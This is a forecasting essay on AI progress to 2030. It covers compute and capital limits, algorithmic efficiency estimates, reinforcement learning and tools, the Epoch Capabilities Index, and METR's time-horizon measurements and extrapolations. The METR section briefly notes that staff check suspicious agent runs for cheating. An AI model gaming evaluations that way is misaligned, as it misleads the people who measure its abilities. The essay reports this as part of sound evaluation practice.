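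The easiest way for leading AI companies to get around a shortage has been to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. That was still only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide. Much of the rest runs systems such as social media recommendations.

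AI companies can't expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. If Google, Meta and xAI expand as well, the spare capacity will run out sooner.

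### Capital

Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, faster growth requires the world to spend more on chips and data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts 2026 spending by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. From the third quarter of 2026, five of those companies were on track to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in.

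AI companies can borrow to cover computing costs that exceed their revenue, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed nearly $50 billion of debt to build capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan, and the lenders can have the machines sold if it defaults.

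Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of this debt, up to a cap. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantee does not remove the risk of an AI bust, because Broadcom would probably have to pay just as demand for its own chips was falling.

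Some people in the industry are already more worried about capital, which The Information describes as the emerging bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that meeting demand for data centers would require almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

Rising costs are harder to avoid in the longer term. If chips get 1.5 times better per dollar each year, quadrupling compute each year requires spending to grow about 2.7 times annually. Spending that starts at $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Without that, capital will probably become the main limit around 2028 or 2029.

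### Human-written text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so if compute grows fivefold each year, training text should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A company that started from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would need more than the whole 30-trillion-token web archive a year later.

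Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply new data fast enough to sustain even the present pace of AI progress. The two main workarounds, model-written text and reinforcement learning, have worked well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. The data shortage will therefore probably slow AI progress more in some subjects than in others. It may hardly affect AI research itself, where agents can change a program, run it and measure the result.

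### Will growth last until 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined limits on power, chips and data, along with delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Reaching it from Grok 4 would require 3.3-fold growth a year from 2025 to 2030, while fivefold annual growth would produce a run about eight times larger. Growth would therefore slow if companies only matched this optimistic estimate.

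A fuller 2025 review, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, found that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would likely continue. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Automated research could also push growth off trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still described the growth in training compute, costs and power as "set to continue through 2030".

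That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's warning in May 2026 that compute growth is not sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Both can be true if the dashboard is about what companies could physically build and the warning is about what they could afford. Growth seems likely to stay close to the present rate through 2027. Growth after that depends on whether AI earns enough to justify spending trillions of dollars a year.

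### What slower compute growth would do

If spending stopped growing, compute growth would eventually fall toward the rate at which chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years instead of 17 months. The slowdown would be gradual, because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to the ones it has. Epoch AI therefore does not expect progress to hit a "wall".

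Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower compute growth would do to time horizons. Their model starts from effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers spend more compute on experiments, but each improvement can make the next one harder to find. The result is:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

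In this equation, γ is how strongly time horizon responds to effective compute, and k is how much growth in algorithmic efficiency each unit of growth in experimental compute produces. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of time horizons, because it slows both the growth of training runs and progress in algorithms. A forecaster who reduces hardware growth but leaves algorithmic progress on its old trend will underestimate the delay.

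The equation gives a steady trend only if γ is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in the same family use nearly the same methods. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. A single slope fit the data well, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

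For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which stay near the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the years of slower growth. If the leveling-off is real, the delays are longer, and AI would reach even 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

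In this model, human researchers could offset only a little of the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

Recent progress is a bigger challenge to the forecast. METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, which is ahead of the old trend. Even if those horizons doubled only every seven months, the rate Whitfill and colleagues assumed, they would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2028. Progress has also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The compute data show no matching jump, so the link between compute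 and capability is looser than the model assumes. A change in training methods can speed up progress without faster compute growth, and a slowdown in compute could matter less than the model predicts.

The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, because it assumes that progress is limited by experimental compute rather than research labor. If millions of AI researchers could find better algorithms without proportionally more experiments, progress could accelerate even while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues accept this and limit their forecast to the period before such an explosion begins.

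## Gains from better algorithms, training and tools

Better methods can raise capability even when compute grows slowly. Some reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and others make a model more capable after pre-training.

### Measuring efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as that level. By 2019, developers could match it with 1/44 of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

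Hernandez and Brown think their figure may greatly understate progress because it only compares the compute needed to match AlexNet. It leaves out what the best networks of 2019 did for the first time, which might have taken an astronomical amount of compute with the methods of 2012.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate for language models, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. By its estimate, developers could match earlier performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, which is a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

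That study measured how well models predict text. Anson Ho and a different team later used benchmark scores instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb / k) times less compute.

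Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods. Ho and colleagues found three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A sixfold gain is 0.78 OOM a year, well above the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. But the estimate depends exponentially on k, so small errors in k change it a lot. The estimate is a fourfold gain a year from the Llama 2 models alone and a twentyfold gain from the Llama 3.1 models. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

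### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate, compounded over the whole period, implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without individual inventions and measured how much compute each invention saved.

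Most of the inventions tested saved less than half the compute. Their savings also overlapped, so a model with all of them gained only a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied together. Even with generous allowances for inventions that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

Their explanation is that the most important inventions save more compute as models grow. The biggest was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to a typical large budget of 2023, the gap becomes 352 times. The Chinchilla correction to the balance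 between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Measured in OOMs, 88% of this gain comes from the first two factors, both of which grow with scale.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the figure of 352 a good deal. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for inventions that change how steeply performance improves with compute, and found their effect negligible. But they had to work from historical models, and because newer models also used more compute, the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the 2024 estimate about tenfold. Their own experiments avoid the problem by changing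 one thing at a time, so they are better evidence that scale matters than for any exact figure.

If they are right, developers with little compute have seen much slower progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. A slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress at the leading companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

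capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, in which researchers developed methods for large scale because companies were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that help at a fixed scale.

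### Why the estimates disagree

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four measures of efficiency, and the fastest yearly rate of improvement is 13 times the slowest. The slowest counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale. The fastest measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, which researchers inferred from falling prices after subtracting the effect of better chips.

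Better training text is another source of disagreement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the methods and data of 2019 with those of 2025 in small training runs. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better models for a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
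|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains at any scale | Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | 0.04 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 0.27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 |
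| Tadepalli, compute to run a model | Science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 0.51 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6× | 0.78 |

The sixfold estimate is higher partly because it covers more, including post-training, which can raise a benchmark score without making the underlying network better at predicting text. Over four years, 0.32 OOM a year adds up to 1.3 OOMs and 0.78 to 3.1, compared with the 2 that Aschenbrenner assumed.

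The estimated rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network runs for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency advantage of such a model over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as companies scale up. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of two, so efficiency doesn't grow by that comparison.

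In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI companies mostly avoid this problem because they probably measure progress every few months. Comparing a new method with last quarter's causes little distortion because the two are used at nearly the same scale. That seems plausible, but companies don't publish those measurements, and Davidson asks them to.

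### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. It also reported that most 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of Claude models' compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

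The estimates of GPT-4's training compute imply that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations used 2.5 to 12.5 times as much. Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOM a year implies that training compute would grow more than 50-fold between GPT-4's release and late 2026. If models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were among the best in the world, most of their advantage over GPT-4 must have come from something other than training compute.

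Estimates from outside the company give algorithms a smaller but still large share. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the growth in capability scores came from software. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%.

Some companies have done large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. Our World in Data published the estimate in December 2026.

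Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports this. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The final training run of a typical Claude model is a small part of that spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

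### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** has mattered more since 2024 than any other gain that Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". Models that get enough practice solving math problems and fixing broken programs learn to test their own work and abandon approaches that aren't working.

The effect is clear in Ho and colleagues' capability scores. GPT-4o scored 1.77, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 2.28 about seven months later. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so this was almost a year's progress. If the two models started from similar base networks, the same improvement from pre-training alone would have taken roughly 20 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 10 times.

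Among later models, GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4.5 (2.65 versus 2.09), even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used a sixth as much training compute.

Developers switched to this kind of training only once, but they can repeat some of the gain by adding harder tasks and more compute. OpenAI's o3 reached 2.51 about four months after o1, and GPT-5 followed four months after that. The gains vary by subject. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code.

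**Longer reasoning** at run time improves answers without changing the network. In 2024, OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score to 83%, but used 64 times as much compute.

A company can buy this gain for any task, but has to pay for it again with every answer. Better algorithms reduce this expense. If they cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 3.2 a year, the same hardware can support about three times as much reasoning a year later. Developers can also shift some of the compute from run time to training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce run-time compute about tenfold.

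### Tools, memory and teams of agents

In 2023, before reasoning models, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training, including tools and supporting software. For each improvement, they estimated how much more training compute would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Adding these gains together could overstate their combined effect, because improvements after training can overlap, as those in pre-training do.

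**Tools** let a model run a program instead of doing long arithmetic in words, and look up facts it doesn't remember. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 without tools correctly answered 25.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. With a Python interpreter and web access, it correctly answered 38.6%. Giving a model a browser is a one-time gain, but developers can keep training it to use the browser better.

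**Memory** matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent on a long job fills that space with old search results and error messages. Developers now let agents delete old material and save notes to files. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the two together improved results by 39% on an internal test of long searches. Deleting old material alone improved them by 29%, so most of the gain came from a step that developers can't repeat many times. Saving notes also leaves the network's weights unchanged, so an agent that reads them has a record of earlier work but hasn't become more skilled through practice, as an employee would.

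**Teams of agents** divide a job into parts and work on them at the same time. In another of Anthropic's 2025 tests, a Claude Opus 4 agent directing several Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90% better on research questions than a single Opus 4 agent. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for one agent. On a public test of web browsing, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in results, so a team is largely a way to use more compute on one job. A company can keep adding agents as long as the job splits into independent parts, so teams are better suited to a broad literature search than to a single difficult bug.

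### Whether the boost from reinforcement learning fades

Some skeptics accept that reinforcement learning sped up progress but expect the effect to be temporary. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress may slow once the compute used for reinforcement learning catches up with the amount companies have available.

Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 to 109, a small increase. Doing it again raises the total to 199, which the company can still manage. A third tenfold increase raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole compute budget.

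People who made this argument expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, so 2026 provides a first test. Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days if we count only from 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. These are mostly software tasks, where reinforcement learning works best, so if its gains were running out, we should have seen it there.

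A possible reply is that the companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead, which kept the overall trend steep. On this reading, progress in 2026 looks fast because Anthropic was later to get a speedup that each company gets only once.

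This is a good reason not to expect the rate to keep doubling. It is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown, because nostalgebraist describes progress as roughly linear after each break. OpenAI's models kept improving at the new, faster rate. The timing also doesn't perfectly match reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the overall index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, though such dates are imprecise.

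The strongest evidence against the objection comes from pre-training, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models (models before post-training). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

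The slow period supports part of the skeptics' argument. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At 0.022 a year, three years of progress would lower the loss by less than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. Capabilities rose quickly in those years while base models barely improved, so most of the gains probably came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But pre-training progress sped up just when those gains were supposed to run out, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reduced the loss to below 0.8.

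Ten months of data from one company isn't enough to tell how long this will last. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so the curve may be less informative about other kinds of text, and the effect of better algorithms can't be separated from that of bigger training runs. Pachocki attributes at least part of the change to "fundamental pretraining advancements" and thinks a similar wave could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

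Compute isn't an immediate obstacle to more reinforcement learning either. If all the training for a typical Claude model costs less than 2% of Anthropic's quarterly compute spending, the company can afford a run ten times larger. A shortage of good tasks may be harder to overcome, especially in fields where no program can check the answer. Pre-training doesn't need a checker, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, its gains will be smaller once growth in compute slows.

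## Putting capability on one scale and extending the trend

More compute and better algorithms matter to a forecast only if they make models more capable. To extend a capability trend, forecasters need a scale that covers both the weakest and strongest models, but no single test has stayed useful long enough to provide one.

### Why benchmarks stop being useful

A benchmark can separate two models only if at least one of them passes part of it. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, and a far weaker model would have scored zero too. Once models score above 90%, as they did on MATH within three years, faulty questions and luck account for much of the difference between their scores.

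Between those extremes, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. It is easiest to understand through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a new training method triples the odds of answering each question correctly. A model that scored 50% would gain 25 points and reach 75%, but a model that scored 95% would gain only about 3 points and reach 98%.

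*A benchmark is a sensor* uses an imagined score for GPT-6 as an example. A score in the middle of a benchmark's range gives the model's overall capability to within about 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index. At a score of 95%, the uncertainty rises to about 4 points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by joining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The underlying formula is:

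expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

C and D aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Models count as capable if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. If a third model took both, its two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so the old and new models can be compared.

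The resulting numbers have no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into expected results on each benchmark, which helps as long as some benchmark is still hard enough for the models being compared.

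A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. It replaces the one capability score with four. A single score is still useful for comparing AI models with one another. Anthropic keeps its own version, and METR estimated that progress on it has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

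### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of skilled human work, a unit anyone can understand. The AI Futures Project has called the metric the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. Writing code to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

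METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The first study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by very slow attempts than an ordinary average. Using an ordinary average would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

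Next, METR runs an AI agent on each task, now usually six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how many minutes the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each time t doubles, log₂(t) goes up by one and the log-odds fall by β.

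Jacob Hilton ran METR's code for *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* and got α = 4.13 and β = 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so:

log₂(t) = 4.13 / 0.70 = 5.9, which gives t ≈ 60 minutes

For an 80% chance the odds are 4, and ln(4) is 1.39:

log₂(t) = (4.13 − 1.39) / 0.70 = 3.9, which gives t ≈ 15 minutes

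The same curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 98% chance on a one-minute task and an 11% chance on an eight-hour one.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. Its slope gives the doubling time. As Fithian notes, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

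The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem.

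A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than have an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

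| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
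| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

Kwa and colleagues suspected that their seven-month doubling time had shortened in 2024. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

Part of that speedup came from the new tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks are better but have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

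In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 10 a year, compared with a factor of 3.3 at the original rate.

As a rough check, the table's increase from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in about 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's estimate, but both rates are much faster than one doubling every seven months. The comparison is imprecise because the table's first and last figures come from different tasks.

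Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. This may have made the models of 2023 and 2024 look more capable than they were, since their horizons were in that range. It doesn't explain the recent speed of progress, because the best models had passed that range by early 2025.

### What the November 2026 update found

By spring 2026, METR had nearly run out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

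For the November update, METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers. METR also compared models directly with the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization, and the models usually matched or beat them.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

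Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But a result of zero useful designs, like GPT-3's zero on HumanEval, doesn't distinguish a model that almost succeeded from one that was far from succeeding. The result is good evidence that models lacked this skill in November 2026, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will have it.

The open-ended tasks matter for the larger forecast because an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, and no program can check that decision right away. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed these tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the 27-hour figure overstates how close AI is to running a research project, and the overstatement will grow as the coding trend continues.

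### Extending the line to a working year

Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling from 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6

A working year is about 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 / 27) = 6.2

The dates then depend on the doubling time:

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | 9 months (fall 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
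| Working year | 6.2 | 22 months (fall 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that their trend would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, later than either date in the table.

An error in the starting point changes these dates less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, each date is later by one doubling, or 3.6 to 7 months. Switching from one doubling time to the other moves the working-year date by 21 months.

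All these dates are for 50% success. In the 2025 study, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, the best models now have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours and need 5 doublings to reach a working month, which would take 18 months at the fast rate or 35 at the slow one.

The calculation also assumes that month-long tasks are like day-long tasks, only longer. Most months-long projects involve other people, but none of METR's original tasks included back-and-forth with a person. Writing for METR, a lead author on the 2025 study asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job unsupervised. The original tasks can't answer that question.

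Difficulty might not keep rising with task length at the same rate. Fithian warns that beyond 30 hours, where the data end, there could be another stretch where longer tasks are barely harder, or one where they quickly become much harder. The extrapolation also assumes a constant growth rate, but slower growth in compute would reduce it and AI that speeds up AI research would raise it.

### Objections and METR's replies

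**The tasks are mostly software.** METR acknowledges this and tried the same method in other fields, where it found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

If both trends have the same doubling time, a gap like that is a fixed delay. A field with horizons 40 times shorter is 5.3 doublings behind, which is 19 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and about three years if they double every seven months.

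The method works less well where the time a task takes humans doesn't predict its difficulty for models. METR found only a weak link for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly track the hours a programmer needs, and METR still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. Forecasters can still calculate a time horizon from a fitted curve in fields like these, but it doesn't mean much.

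**Few tasks are long, and most of the long ones have only estimated human times.** In Time Horizon 1.1, 31 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and staff or other experts estimated the rest. Timing is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million.

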